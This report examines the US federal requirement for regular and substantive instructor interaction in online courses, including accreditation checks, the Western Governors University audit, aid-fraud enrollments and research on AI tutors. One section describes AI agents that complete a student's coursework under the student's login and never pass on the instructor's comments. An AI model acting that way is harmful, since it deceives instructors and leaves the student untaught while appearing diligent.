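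Talking to the instructor may be the hardest check to fake. A reviewer picks two or three comments and asks why the instructor made them and what the student did next. An instructor who read the reports can answer without preparation. At 15 minutes for each of 56 sampled courses, the conversations would take 14 hours, about as long as the reviewers might already spend reading the courses. ACCJC's teams already interview some faculty and students during site visits. But under its protocol, the reviewers "are not evaluating individual instructors", and questions about one instructor's comments come close to such an evaluation. At a unionized college, the faculty would expect to negotiate over these conversations.

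Privacy law is less of an obstacle than colleges sometimes think. According to ACCJC, the Department allows a college to disclose student records to an accreditor for its accrediting work. A college may still have reason not to collect more records, since anything it stores can leak. A reasonable compromise would be to keep permissions and session notes for every course, but look at drafts and talk to instructors only for courses in the random sample.

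### AI agents that do the coursework

Records of student activity have the same weakness. An AI agent with a student's password can open the lessons, take the quizzes, write the discussion posts and hand in the essays, and the platform's records will look like those of a diligent student. Most of the concern has been about cheating, but such use also interferes with the interaction requirement.

An AI agent that hands in decent work on time never triggers an alert. A student who uses one and has learned nothing since week two therefore looks like one who needs no help, and the instructor spends her time on others. Even if her teaching is impeccable, she may read an essay closely and write a thoughtful comment that the student never sees, because the agent wrote the essay and doesn't pass the comment on.

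Colleges must already have a way to verify that the person who registers for an online course is the one who takes part in it. ACCJC checks for this, and it verified that Reedley College had such procedures in the same review in which it faulted the college's interaction with students. But a common method is a secure login, which was meant to stop impostors who lacked the password, and a student who uses an AI agent willingly gives it the password. Supervised exams and live conversations about the student's own work are better checks, and the conversations are also substantive interaction.

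### Fake enrollments

Some online enrollments have no real student behind them. In a common form of aid fraud, criminals use stolen or invented identities to apply to a college, enroll in online courses and request federal aid. The college deducts its charges and pays out the remainder, and the criminals disappear. Community colleges are good targets because they admit nearly everyone and charge little, which leaves more of the grant to pay out. Asynchronous courses are especially convenient for the criminals because nobody has to appear on screen.

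The Associated Press reported in June 2025 that California's community colleges had about 1.2 million fraudulent applications in 2024 and 223,000 suspected fake enrollments. Thieves stole at least $11.1 million in federal, state and local aid that the colleges could not recover. Most attempts evidently failed, but colleges had to catch them one by one, and each fake student who enrolled took a seat that a real student might have wanted.

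The same month, the Department said it had flagged nearly 150,000 suspect identities in current aid applications. It told colleges to check a government photo ID for certain first-time applicants, in person or on a live video call. This check confirms that a real person applied, but not who later does the coursework.

A fake student has to look active for the first few weeks to collect the money. That used to take some effort for each identity, which limited how many one person could run. Language models have removed most of that effort, because they can write class introductions for a hundred fake students, each in a different style.

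The interaction requirement can help uncover fake students if the instructor is paying attention. A question about something specific a student wrote, or an invitation to a short call, is harder to answer than a quiz. But fake students also take up time the requirement is meant to secure for real ones. Suppose ten of the 35 students in the statistics course are fake and all of them stop work in week four. The software flags them, and at ten minutes a message, the instructor spends an hour and forty minutes writing to them. Those messages would count as evidence that she had met her duty to reach out.

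### An opportunity that nobody takes up

Because the rule requires only an opportunity for interaction, scheduled office hours count even if no student attends, and ACCJC tells colleges this. The allowance is fair to students, many of whom enroll online because they can't be anywhere at a fixed time. But it means that a course with no real students could satisfy the whole definition. Suppose that all 35 accounts in the statistics course belong to AI agents or fraudsters. The instructor holds seven live sessions that no one attends, comments carefully on 105 reports written by software, and messages every account that falls behind. She has offered direct instruction and given feedback on a schedule, with monitoring and outreach, so a reviewer would correctly mark the course as compliant under the rule.

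A real course would rarely be this bad, but partly empty ones are plausible, and the review would not distinguish between them. The definition concerns what the college does. Other rules, on identity, attendance and withdrawal, are supposed to establish that the student exists, and a different office usually handles them. The instructor may be the only employee who sees both the college's teaching and the evidence that a student is there, because she knows who turned up and whether the person on the call could explain the report. If she records attendance at her live sessions, a student's seven absences in a row would not breach the interaction requirement, but they would give the financial aid office a good reason to find out who is enrolled.

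## How federal auditors test courses and what failure costs

When an accreditor finds too little interaction, it usually gives the college time to improve. Federal auditors instead determine whether the college was entitled to the aid it has already received. In September 2017 the Department's Inspector General recommended that Western Governors University (WGU), one of the largest online universities in the country, return $712,670,616. Sixteen months later, in a decision covering the same courses and year, the Department asked for about $2,600.

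### Who audits and who decides

Every college in the Title IV programs must hire an independent auditor each year to check that it follows the aid rules. Federal Student Aid, the office that runs the programs, also carries out its own program reviews. The Inspector General audits colleges too, usually when there is some concern about one of them, according to *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2018) by the National Student Legal Defense Network, a students' rights nonprofit.

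An Inspector General's audit ends in recommendations, which the office cannot enforce, as Bidwell notes in *ED's Inspector General Finds Western Governors University Not Title IV Eligible*. Federal Student Aid studies the audit report and drafts a final audit determination, the letter stating what the college owes. The Inspector General reviews the draft, and the college can appeal the final version.

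### How Western Governors divided the teaching

Nineteen state governors founded WGU in 1997 as a nonprofit online university. Its students pay a flat fee for each six-month term and can finish a course as soon as they pass its assessments. The auditors examined the award year from July 2013 to June 2014, when 61,180 students enrolled and a term cost between $2,890 and $4,250.

WGU split the traditional professor's job among several kinds of staff. The audit report, the U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General's *Western Governors University Was Not Eligible to Participate* (2017), describes five roles:

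| Role | Work | Contact with students | Did the auditors count them as instructors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student mentor | Advises on the program, study pace and university policies | A phone call every week or two | No |
| Course mentor | Explains the content of a course as a subject expert | Some webinars and group meetings, otherwise mostly when a student asks | Yes |
| Evaluator | Assesses written tasks and comments on them | After a student submits a task | Yes |
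| Product manager | Develops and manages programs | Generally none | No |
| Council member | Helps approve the curriculum | Generally none | No |

The student mentors had regular contact with students but did not teach. The course mentors and evaluators taught, but the university had not planned regular contact between them and students in most of the courses the auditors examined.

The auditors read job descriptions and the accreditor's reports and interviewed staff to decide who was an instructor. The accreditor, the Northwest Commission on Colleges and Universities, recognized all five groups as faculty, but it described student mentors as advisers and course mentors as the people who taught the curriculum. An associate provost told the auditors that student mentors were not subject experts. All six student mentors the auditors interviewed described work that did not include teaching course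 content.

### How the auditors tested the courses

The definitions in the 2020 rule did not yet exist, so the auditors used the ordinary meanings of "instructor", "regular" and "substantive". They checked whether someone who taught the subject was in contact with students about it reasonably often throughout the course, and whether that contact was not primarily initiated by students.

The auditors examined the 102 courses required for the university's three largest degree programs, in business management, school teaching and nursing. For each course they read the outline, the suggested weekly schedule and the calendar of live events, and counted the substantive interactions the university had planned. They counted only contact with a course mentor and written tasks that each student submitted and an evaluator commented on.

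The auditors excluded several things that the university considered interaction. Many courses used computer-marked tests, after which students received an automated "coaching report" on what they had not yet understood. The auditors did not count these reports because no instructor had prepared them for the student. They also did not count recorded webinars, videos or readings, but would have if the course had required students to contact an instructor afterwards or join a discussion that an instructor moderated. Many outlines told students that a course mentor was available if they wanted help. The auditors did not count that as planned interaction because the student had to initiate it.

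Of the 102 courses, 69 failed. The auditors found that 32 of these had no planned substantive interaction, 27 had one and 10 had two. Each interaction was an evaluator's response to a written task. None of the 69 had a scheduled meeting or webinar with a course mentor. The auditors reached no conclusion on the other 33 courses because they already had enough to decide the case.

According to the university, the auditors' working papers counted a course as distance education if it had at least three live events or individually submitted tasks, in any combination. The U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General replied that it had relied on all the evidence, not only the number of tasks. But a threshold of three is consistent with the results, because every failed course had two or fewer planned interactions. A fixed number is a crude test of regularity, since three comments may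 be plenty in a three-week course but too few in a four-month one.

The university would have exceeded the limit even if the auditors had passed every course with one or two planned interactions. They counted 32,927 students, or 53.8 percent of the university's students, who took at least one of the 32 courses with no planned interaction.

The documents were weaker evidence. The university did not track which version of an outline applied in which term, so the auditors relied on an administrator's written assurance that they had the right ones. The auditors were also testing how the courses were designed, and an outline can omit much of what instructors do.

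### How 69 courses put all the aid at risk

The 69 courses that failed were 7 percent of the 980 WGU offered, far below the 50 percent limit on correspondence courses.

The limit on students is also set at half. Under the Department's handbook at the time, a student who took even one correspondence course in the year counted as a correspondence student. Many of the 69 courses were general education courses that students in other programs also needed. The auditors found that 37,899 of the 61,180 students, or 62 percent, had taken at least one of them, which was above the limit of 30,590.

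A college that breaks either limit becomes ineligible on the last day of that award year, in this case 30 June 2014. The auditors therefore asked for the return of all the aid the university received in the next two years, which was $331,617,338 in the first and $381,053,278 in the second. This included aid to students who never took any of the 69 courses. Under this finding, they asked for nothing from 2013–14, the year the courses failed.

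Calculating the debt this way makes a slow audit expensive for the college. The auditors began work at the university in November 2014 and published their report almost three years later. They also recommended that the university return any aid it received after June 2016. If aid had continued at the 2015–16 rate until the Department's decision in January 2019, the total would have reached about $1.7 billion.

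The auditors also found problems with the timing of aid payments. Of the nine full-time students whose records they examined, only one had the 52 weeks of planned instruction a year that the university's own definition of an academic year required, and six had fewer than the legal minimum of 30. In a separate finding, the auditors asked for $10,509 that the university should have returned for students who had left or never started.

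### The university's reply

Scott Pulsipher, the university's president, rejected the findings and accused the auditors of applying an "antiquated interpretation of instruction and faculty roles". The university's written reply is more than thirty pages long, and the auditors answered its main points in the final report.

The university argued first that student mentors were faculty because the accreditor said so, and that federal officials should not overrule an accreditor on academic matters. If the mentors counted, almost every student had regular contact with an instructor. The auditors answered that the statute requires interaction with "the instructor", and that they had not denied that student mentors were faculty. The auditors seem right on the law, especially since the accreditor had described the mentors as advisers. But according to the university, student mentors held at least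 a master's degree, went through the coaching reports with students and helped them prepare for assessments.

The university also argued that the automated reports, simulations, adaptive software and the rest of its interactive curriculum counted as interaction with an instructor because faculty had designed them. The auditors replied that this would make the difference between distance education and correspondence study meaningless, because faculty design nearly every course. They also cited the Department's warning, in explaining its 2006 rule, that a college might otherwise qualify by adding a little email contact with a grader to what was essentially a correspondence course. A college that wanted to count an AI tutor today because its professors had configured it would be making the same argument as the university.

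The complaint that the auditors had counted only live contact was mistaken. They had accepted evaluators' written comments, which students read whenever they like.

The university argued more convincingly that the outlines showed only part of the teaching. It said course mentors used data to find struggling students and then called or emailed them. Such help can't be scheduled in advance, and no law required the university to list it in a syllabus. The auditors answered that the university had produced no evidence that course mentors did this regularly. One course mentor had estimated that about half of students needed no individual help. The university was in the best position to produce the evidence, but the auditors could also have looked for it in the mentors' notes on conversations with students, since the auditors used those notes elsewhere in the audit.

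The university and its supporters also pointed to results. It reported nearly 70,000 graduates since 2012, with less debt and higher employment rates than the national average. The auditors said they had not assessed educational quality. WCET called this "astonishing" and objected that the auditors counted only interaction that a faculty member started, on the faculty member's schedule. That criticism is partly unfair, since the auditors were stating the scope of their audit and the law did not make eligibility depend on graduates' debts or jobs. WCET's more serious complaint was that the Inspector General had added new criteria from one audit to the next without telling colleges how to comply.

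### What the 2014 letter said

The U.S. Department of Education gave some guidance in letter GEN-14-23, *Competency-Based Education Programs* (2014), but did not publish it until 19 December 2014. By then the audited year had been over for almost six months, and the auditors had begun their work at the university the month before.

The letter said that interaction with instructors had to be a required part of the program. Contact that was "wholly optional" or happened only when the student asked for it did not count as regular and substantive, and neither did "merely grading" a test or paper.

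The letter also accepted that a college could divide an instructor's duties, so that one person helped students plan their studies, another assessed their work and a third answered questions about content. But contact counted toward the requirement only if the person met the accreditor's standards for teaching the subject under discussion. The accreditor also had to judge that the college had devoted enough faculty to the program.

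Both sides could therefore use the letter. The university quoted the passage on divided roles, which seemed to describe its model. The condition about qualifications supported the auditors' position, because a student mentor without subject expertise could hardly meet a standard for teaching the subject.

The U.S. Department of Education's *Applying for Title IV Eligibility for Direct Assessment (Competency-Based) Programs* (2024) replaced the letter and refers colleges to a page of updated answers. Direct assessment programs measure progress only by what students can demonstrate, without counting credit hours. In the 2024 letter, the Department asks colleges applying for approval of such a program to explain how students will interact with faculty "on a regular and substantive basis".

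The current rule is more lenient than the 2014 letter on optional contact, since it accepts scheduled office hours that students may skip.

### Why the Department asked for $2,607

The Department's leaders disagreed with the auditors about the university. Within days of the audit, the Salt Lake Tribune's *Feds offer compliments to Western Governors University in response to report* (2017) quoted a Department statement praising the "innovative student-first model" and saying it had support from both parties. Education Next's *In the News* later noted that nobody had expected the Trump administration to carry out the auditors' recommendations.

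Federal Student Aid announced on 11 January 2019 that it had found the university eligible. It sought $2,607 for mistakes involving one student, instead of the $10,509 in the audit. The auditors had questioned $712,681,125 in all.

The main reason was that the rules were unclear. According to Higher Ed Dive, an education news site, the decision letter cited "the ambiguity of the law and regulations and the lack of clear guidance" during the audit period. It concluded that the university had made a reasonable, good-faith effort to provide the interaction. Federal Student Aid also drew on the 2014 letter's acceptance of divided faculty roles, although it was issued after the audited year.

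The accreditor's approval was the other reason. The U.S. Department of Education said in its announcement that Federal Student Aid had considered the accreditor's favorable findings on the academic model and examined the university's records of contact between students and academic staff. The auditors had looked for interaction in the plans for each course, so the two offices used somewhat different evidence. On the weeks of instruction, Federal Student Aid found that the definition of instructional time conflicted with the definition of distance education, which allows students to study at different times. It left the accreditor to decide whether courses had enough content.

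The Department added that the Inspector General had ultimately agreed that the decision could be issued, which is not the same as agreeing that the audit had been wrong. The reasons the Department made public do not amount to a ruling that student mentors were instructors. Federal Student Aid told the university to make sure that its programs met the definition in the 2014 letter.

The decision is therefore a poor precedent for a college that wants to replace instructors now. The leniency depended on the lack of clear guidance in 2013, and the 2020 rule defined all three disputed words. Under the current definition, auditors would probably still exclude the student mentors, who were not responsible for delivering course content. The course mentors' calls to struggling students would help the university more than they did in 2017, provided it could document them. The university would also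 need a schedule of contact in every course.

The size of the recommended repayment may also have made it harder to impose. The university enrolled 98,627 students in autumn 2017, and if repayment had forced it to close, many of them would have lost a college that was serving them reasonably well. The Department's announcement does not mention this, but the officials deciding the case would have known it.

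### Other audits

Before the Western Governors case, the Inspector General had conducted a similar audit of Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College. WCET, which had followed that case since 2012, believed in September 2017 that the audit's recommendations were still unresolved. A college could therefore go five years without knowing whether it owed anything. WCET also worried that other colleges were using its blog post about the audit as guidance because the Department had explained so little.

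According to the National Student Legal Defense Network, a second audit from 2012, of how Colorado Technical University administered student aid, also related to the interaction requirement. In December 2018 the network asked the Department for its final decisions on Colorado Technical and WGU, and for every audit or program review determination since 2012 that contained the phrase "regular and substantive interaction".

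The National Student Legal Defense Network reports that the Department answered the Colorado Technical request in May 2019 and the broader one that September, with a file so large that the download link carries a warning. The phrase "regular and substantive interaction" had evidently come up in decisions that never made the news, although a letter can mention the requirement without finding a violation. All of these decisions predate the 2020 rule, so they are a better guide to how the Department read the phrase when it was undefined than to what it would decide today.

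### How the count of students changed

The 2020 rule left both limits in place but changed who counts toward the second. A student now counts as enrolled in correspondence courses only if such courses make up at least half of the student's courses in the award year. The U.S. Department of Education described this as a clarification, but it could determine the outcome of an audit for a college like WGU.

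The following examples are invented. Each college has 1,000 students and offers 100 courses.

| College | Correspondence courses | Who takes them | Students counted before | Students counted now | Result before | Result now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Every student, among 8 courses in the year | 1,000 | 0 | Ineligible | Eligible |
| B | 1 | Every student, among 2 courses in the year | 1,000 | 1,000 | Ineligible | Ineligible |
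| C | 50 | 499 students, who take nothing else | 499 | 499 | Eligible | Eligible |
| D | 50 | 500 students, who take nothing else | 500 | 500 | Ineligible | Ineligible |
| E | 51 | 300 students, who take nothing else | 300 | 300 | Ineligible | Ineligible |

Under the old count, College A would have lost all its aid because of one badly designed required course. It is now safe. College B has the same flawed course, but its students are part-time and take only two courses a year, so that one course makes each of them a correspondence student. The change therefore protects colleges with full-time students much better than those whose students fit one or two courses around a job, as many online students do.

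Colleges C, D and E differ only slightly. A college may offer exactly half of its courses by correspondence, as C does, but it may not have half of its students in them. College D has one student too many, and College E loses its eligibility because it has one course too many, even though 70 percent of its students never take a correspondence course. The current regulation, *Conditions of institutional ineligibility* in the eCFR, still uses "more than 50 percent" for courses and "fifty percent or more" for students.

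It is unclear whether WGU would have passed under the new count. Its three largest programs had 13,885 students on federal aid, and two thirds of their required courses had failed. Even if all of those students had counted toward the limit, WGU would have lost eligibility only if at least 16,705 students in its other programs had also taken half or more of their courses from the 69 that failed. The audit does not report how many did. To find out, the auditors would have had to check each student's courses for the year and probably review many more of the other 878 courses. The new count therefore also makes it harder to prove that a college has broken the limit.

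### When one decision affects every course

When a college gets half of its courses wrong, the failures usually share a cause. The flaw the auditors found at WGU was in how it staffed its courses, so it affected many of them at once. A college that uses the same AI system throughout its online teaching takes a similar risk.

Suppose a college has 600 courses, 250 of them online, and 10,000 students. Of those students, 5,200 take at least half of their courses online, and 6,000 receive federal aid averaging $8,000 each per year. As in the lean plan for the statistics course, each online course meets the interaction requirement only because the instructor writes to students who fall behind. The college considers giving that job to an AI agent.

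| Who writes to struggling students | Correspondence courses | Students who count | Status | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructors, in every course | 0 of 600 | 0 | Eligible | None |
| An agent, in 40 online courses | 40 of 600 (7%) | 300 (3%) | Eligible | $900,000 in grants that year |
| An agent, in all 250 online courses | 250 of 600 (42%) | 5,200 (52%) | Ineligible | $48 million a year from the next award year, as well as overpaid grants in the first |

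The middle row assumes that the 40 courses make up a complete program for 300 full-time students and that nobody else takes them. Each student received a $6,000 Pell Grant. As correspondence students they were entitled to only half of that, so the college overpaid each of them by $3,000. Their loans may also have been too large, because the cost of attendance that limits a correspondence student's aid generally leaves out ordinary living expenses. A college can therefore owe a substantial sum while staying far below the limits.

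In the last row, the college stays below the limit on courses but exceeds the limit on students. All 6,000 aid recipients, on campus and online, lose their grants and loans at that college. The college might not find out for years. If auditors arrived three years later, it could have to repay the aid for each year since, as the Inspector General proposed for WGU.

A college can work out both percentages itself at the end of each award year from its course list and enrollment records. Doing so twice would be sensible, once with the courses it is sure about and once with every doubtful course counted as correspondence. If the second calculation is close to either limit, the doubtful courses are the ones to fix first.

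### Appealing a finding

A college that disputes a final determination can ask the Department to review it. The request must identify the disputed issues and facts and state the college's position and the reasons for it, according to the regulation as reprinted on CustomsMobile.

Under 34 C.F.R. § 668.113, the Department relies on the accreditor's requirements regarding "qualifications for instruction" in disputes over whether a course was distance education. It also relies on the accreditor's requirements on whether the work required for a credit hour matches common practice in higher education, an issue close to the auditors' second finding against WGU.

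The provision applies narrowly to distance education. An accreditor's standards can establish that a teaching assistant with a bachelor's degree was qualified to lead discussions. But the provision does not require the Department to accept an accreditor's view that three live sessions in a term were enough, or that an instructor contacted struggling students promptly. The general approval that helped WGU in 2019 also would not rebut a finding that a course had no schedule of interaction.

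It might not have settled the question of the student mentors either. The Northwest Commission called them faculty, but its handbook distinguished faculty with teaching responsibilities from other faculty, and its reviewers said the mentors advised and counseled students. The university would have needed a standard that qualified the mentors to teach the courses in question, and evidence that it had made them responsible for the content.

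Before courses begin, a college that divides teaching among several roles should therefore have its accreditor's written answer on who is qualified. A supportive letter sent after the audit would probably help less, because the regulation refers to the accreditor's requirements, not its opinion of the college.

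## What contact with instructors and with AI does for students

The federal rule makes colleges pay for instructors' time on the assumption that contact with an instructor helps online students. Researchers have mostly tested this by comparing courses that already differ in how much contact they offer, which can show that more contact goes with better grades but not that it causes them. AI tutors have been tested in more randomized trials, which can show cause, but many of these trials lasted only a lesson or two.

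### Contact with instructors

Jaggars and Xu's *Predicting online student outcomes and course quality* (2013), from Columbia University's Community College Research Center, rated 23 online courses at two community colleges in four areas of quality. Students earned higher grades in courses with better interpersonal interaction. From course observations and interviews, the researchers also concluded that frequent, effective contact with an instructor encourages students to commit to the course. But with only 23 courses, a few unusually good teachers could have produced the difference in grades.

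Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) later published a much larger study of the same kind, *Interaction-Oriented Instructional Practices Show Promise in Enhancing Overall Performance*. They surveyed online instructors in a state system of more than 20 community colleges in fall 2019 and matched 369 of them to 10,107 student enrollments. The instructors reported how often they did things such as comment on work, hold live sessions, send reminders and set group projects, and the researchers combined the answers into an index.

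Students whose instructors scored one standard deviation higher on the index earned grades 0.05 standard deviations higher and were 2 percentage points more likely to pass with a C or better. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.05 would move a student in the middle of a class to about the 52nd percentile, and a gain of 0.3 would move that student to about the 62nd. The association is real but small, especially compared with the 13-point gap in pass rates that the same study found between underrepresented minority students and others.

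Xu and colleagues found no detectable link between academic contact and grades, passing or enrollment in the next term. They defined academic contact as feedback on work, replies on discussion boards and live sessions, much the same activities that the federal rule counts as substantive. Contact about managing the course, such as reminders and quick answers on logistics, was associated with a slightly higher chance of enrolling again, but the rule gives a college almost no credit for it. Students were also a little more likely to pass where instructors had them work together or get to know each other.

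Outreach to struggling students stood out among the kinds of contact. For each unit increase in the outreach their instructor reported, minority students' grades rose by 0.12 standard deviations more than other students' did, and their pass rate rose by 4 percentage points more. Other students' results did not change. The rule requires similar outreach.

The study found no link for academic contact, but this doesn't mean that feedback is useless. Nearly all the instructors said they commented on student work every week or two, so the study compares plenty of feedback with slightly more. It doesn't include any courses where instructors gave no feedback, as would happen in a software-led course.

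The positive results also call for caution. Instructors described their own teaching and awarded the grades, and fewer than one in five of those contacted are in the data. An instructor who writes to students often may also mark generously. Enrollment in the next term is a better test because the instructor doesn't control it, and the overall index had no significant link to it. Of the 36 associations the researchers estimated for the six kinds of contact, six were statistically significant, compared with about two expected by chance. One of the six is hard to explain: minority students were less likely than others to return when instructors shared more about themselves.

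Better causal evidence comes from an experiment that was not about online courses. In *My Professor Cares* (Carrell and Kurlaender, 2023), professors sent randomly chosen students personal emails with feedback on how they were doing and advice on how to succeed. Underrepresented students who got the emails thought better of the professor and earned higher grades. Over the next several years, they were also more likely to stay in college, accumulate credits and complete a degree.

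But we can't tell from the experiment why the emails worked. They may have helped by giving students information, which software could also supply, or by making students feel that a professor had noticed them. An AI agent writing in the professor's name might produce the same feeling until students found out that the professor hadn't written the emails.

Software can help identify students who may need support. Hasan and Khan (2023), in *An AI-based intervention for improving undergraduate STEM learning*, trained forecasting models on data from 537 students who had taken a course in the previous three years, and based messages to current students on the forecasts. In a randomized trial with 65 undergraduates, the messages raised the share who passed. The trial was too small to estimate the size of the increase reliably, and Hasan and Khan called for larger ones.

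None of this work establishes what contact does for underprepared students, the group the Department was most concerned about in 2020, and race is a poor substitute for a measure of preparation. Xu and colleagues' review of earlier research offers suggestive evidence. At open-access colleges, completion and pass rates are often lower in fully online courses than in courses on campus, and the gaps between racial and socioeconomic groups widen online. Students who struggle online also tend to blame a lack of connection with the instructor and classmates, as in the interviews that a commenter cited to the Department. They may be right about the cause, or they may only be describing what it felt like to fail.

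### AI tutors in controlled trials

The best-known trial favoring AI tutoring took place in a Harvard physics course in fall 2023. Half of the 194 students worked through a lesson at home with an AI tutor while the other half solved problems together in class with an instructor's guidance, and the groups swapped the next week (Harvard Gazette, *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled*, 2024). Students averaged 4.4 on the test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class, and by the preliminary analysis they learned about twice as much with the tutor. They also reported feeling more engaged and motivated with it.

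The comparison was demanding because the class used a method its teachers had refined over many years. But the AI tutor was not independent of those teachers. According to The Hechinger Report, Kestin, who taught the course and led the study, gave it the same feedback notes he planned to use in class. The trial covered two lessons in one course at a very selective university, and Kestin said that AI tutors should help students prepare for in-person teaching, not replace it.

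Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey one of two AI tutors, or none, while they practiced mathematics. One tutor behaved like standard ChatGPT and improved students' grades on the practice problems by 48 percent. The other had instructions designed to protect learning, such as giving hints instead of solutions, and improved those grades by 127 percent.

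After the researchers took the tools away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had AI. The safeguards largely prevented that loss, but the 127 percent advantage seen in practice disappeared. Judging these tutors by students' work while they were using them would therefore have been badly misleading, and a college makes the same mistake if it judges its own tutor by completed exercises. Asking the students would not have helped much, because Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that those who used AI, including the high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning.

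*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment in which 211 Middlebury College undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use ordinary ChatGPT scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than those who were not on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards. A week later, again without AI, they were still 0.21 standard deviations ahead, although that estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

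Much of the difference between the two trials seems to come from how students used the chatbot. Most of the Middlebury students who used it asked it to explain things, and their advantage on the test lasted. The few who had it write for them handed in much better essays on the day but had no advantage a week later. Students chose how to use AI, so the two groups may have differed to begin with. But Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments that randomly steered learners toward different ways of using the same tool. In four of them, learners pushed to work with the AI instead of letting it do the work scored higher afterwards. Across 14 earlier studies, AI improved learning by an average of 0.19 standard deviations.

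These trials were short. The trial that comes closest to testing AI over a whole term ran from spring 2025 to spring 2026. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, recruited 55 classes in statistics, data analysis and similar subjects, with 7,200 students. They randomly assigned classes to start using AI immediately or a term later, and each instructor designed the tools for their own class. Some built tutors that asked questions before giving answers, and others built simulated clients for students to interview.

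Li and colleagues measured learning with supervised exams that did not allow AI, and compared the change in each class with its results in earlier years. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations with each class weighted equally and by 0.32 with each student weighted equally. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about half a standard deviation. Student engagement and satisfaction did not change detectably.

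This trial is the strongest evidence that AI can improve a college course, but instructors taught every class, both with and without AI. It therefore supports using a chatbot alongside an active accountant, as in the accounting course. It doesn't show how students would do if the accountant withdrew.

Other results are more modest. *Development and Preliminary Evaluation of a Teacher-Supervised AI-Assisted Closed-Loop Learning Model* reports a cluster-randomized trial with 386 students in an eight-week animal physiology laboratory course at Foshan University in China. Students who used AI under a teacher's supervision averaged 94 on the final exam, compared with 89 for the others, but the AI group's advantage in a later course was small and not statistically significant. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found only marginally significant gains on a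 delayed test of school mathematics, and only when the tutor was part of a program that required students to master each exercise.

*Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) reports that students in a cybersecurity course who actively used an AI tutor in a module got almost exactly the same grades as those who barely used it. Students weren't randomly assigned to use the tutor, so if weaker students used it more often, it may have helped them catch up.

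The trials provide the least evidence on whether students finish. In the Middlebury experiment, 97 percent of students returned for the second session, but they earned $50 for attending both sessions and only $5 for attending one. In the study by Li and colleagues, AI did not change engagement, which they measured from attendance, homework and activity on the course platform. These were the closest measures to persistence in their data.

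### AI that works through a teacher

In some trials, a human tutor checks the AI's messages before students see them. The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) ran one with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. A model drafted each message in a mathematics chat, and tutors approved 76.4 percent of the drafts with little or no editing. Pupils with this support solved 66.2 percent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 percent for pupils who chatted with human tutors alone.

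The tutors checked every draft, including the three quarters they left nearly unchanged, so a count of edits would have missed most of their work. In interviews, some said they had learned new teaching methods from the model. The trial can't show how much the checking contributed, because no pupils received unchecked drafts.

In another design, students don't see the AI. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* describes Tutor CoPilot, which suggests to a human tutor what to say next. The trial involved 783 tutors and 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6, most from low-income families. Students did somewhat better when their tutors had the software. A college version would count under the federal rule if the tutor was a qualified instructor.

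Students are mostly positive about AI help. In Li and colleagues' survey, students who thought the AI had improved the course outnumbered those who thought it had made it worse by 16 to 1, although fewer than half of the students replied. Respondents liked having unlimited practice problems and not having to go to office hours for every small question. Of those who suggested changes, about 9 percent wanted less AI in class and 3 percent asked for continued human support.

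The complaints tend to come from students who are stuck. *Development and Implementation of an AI Tutor To Scaffold Problem-Solving* reports that users of an AI chemistry tutor disliked being asked to think again when they didn't know the next step. They also objected that it wouldn't let them solve a problem in their own order. This tutor withheld answers for the same reason as the safer tutor in Turkey. Good teachers also withhold answers, but they notice when to stop doing so.

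The benefit of AI feedback also seems to depend on what students do with it. The *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) followed students practicing therapy skills with a simulated client over five weeks and randomly varied the review after each session. AI feedback combined with reflection on single remarks raised students' ratings of how useful the practice was by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale. AI feedback combined with reflection on the whole session made no difference. The ratings cover only 91 sessions, and students' sense of having learned is weak evidence that they did.

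An AI tutor can also change how much students talk to the instructor. About a quarter of the instructors in Li and colleagues' trial noted changes in how students used human support, and one reported fewer emails about logistics and fewer visits to office hours. That may free the instructor for better work, but it also removes one of the usual ways of finding out which students are lost. Four of the 25 instructors partly made up for this by reading the chat logs to see where students went wrong.

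### What a good tutor may not supply

A defender of the interaction requirement could accept every favorable trial of AI tutoring and still want a person in the course. A trial finding that an AI tutor explains regression well for an hour does not show that it can notice a failing student, keep her in the course for 15 weeks, or be held accountable for the result.

Hasan and Khan's trial suggests that noticing is the easiest of these for software, but a tutor that waits for questions doesn't do it. Half of the instructors in Li and colleagues' trial described uneven use, and one said that some students used the AI heavily while the rest used it once. The students who most need help may never open the chat window, so a college has to add something that contacts them. It is not yet known whether a message from an AI agent would bring them back as well as one from the professor.

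The evidence on persistence favors human instructors, but only because researchers have studied persistence mainly in connection with human contact. Carrell and Kurlaender followed students for years after a professor emailed them. The AI trials have mostly measured test scores, days or weeks after the lesson, among students who showed up. An online student who drops out in week five learns very little from the last ten weeks, however good the AI tutor is, and she isn't counted in the average exam score.

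No trial measures how having an instructor who is answerable for a course affects students, and it's hard to see how one could. Suppose the chatbot in the accounting course teaches 35 students the wrong way to depreciate a truck, and the marking software, built on the same model, accepts their answers. The instructor can correct the lesson, change the grades and explain the mistake, and the college can discipline her if she refuses. A student with only the software has to find somebody at the college who will take responsibility. This is a reason to put a person in charge of a course, but a weaker reason to require that person to hold a session every two weeks. The argument is also weaker when one instructor is nominally responsible for a thousand students.

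### Whether the rule protects jobs instead of learning

The opposing argument is that a rule about who speaks to the student protects instructors' jobs or colleges' habits rather than learning. If a student learns as much from software as from a person, requiring the person makes the course more expensive without making it better. Students bear much of that cost, and those who can't afford the course don't appear in any study of contact. The rule also doesn't measure learning, so a course passes or fails on instructor contact, however good or poor its results.

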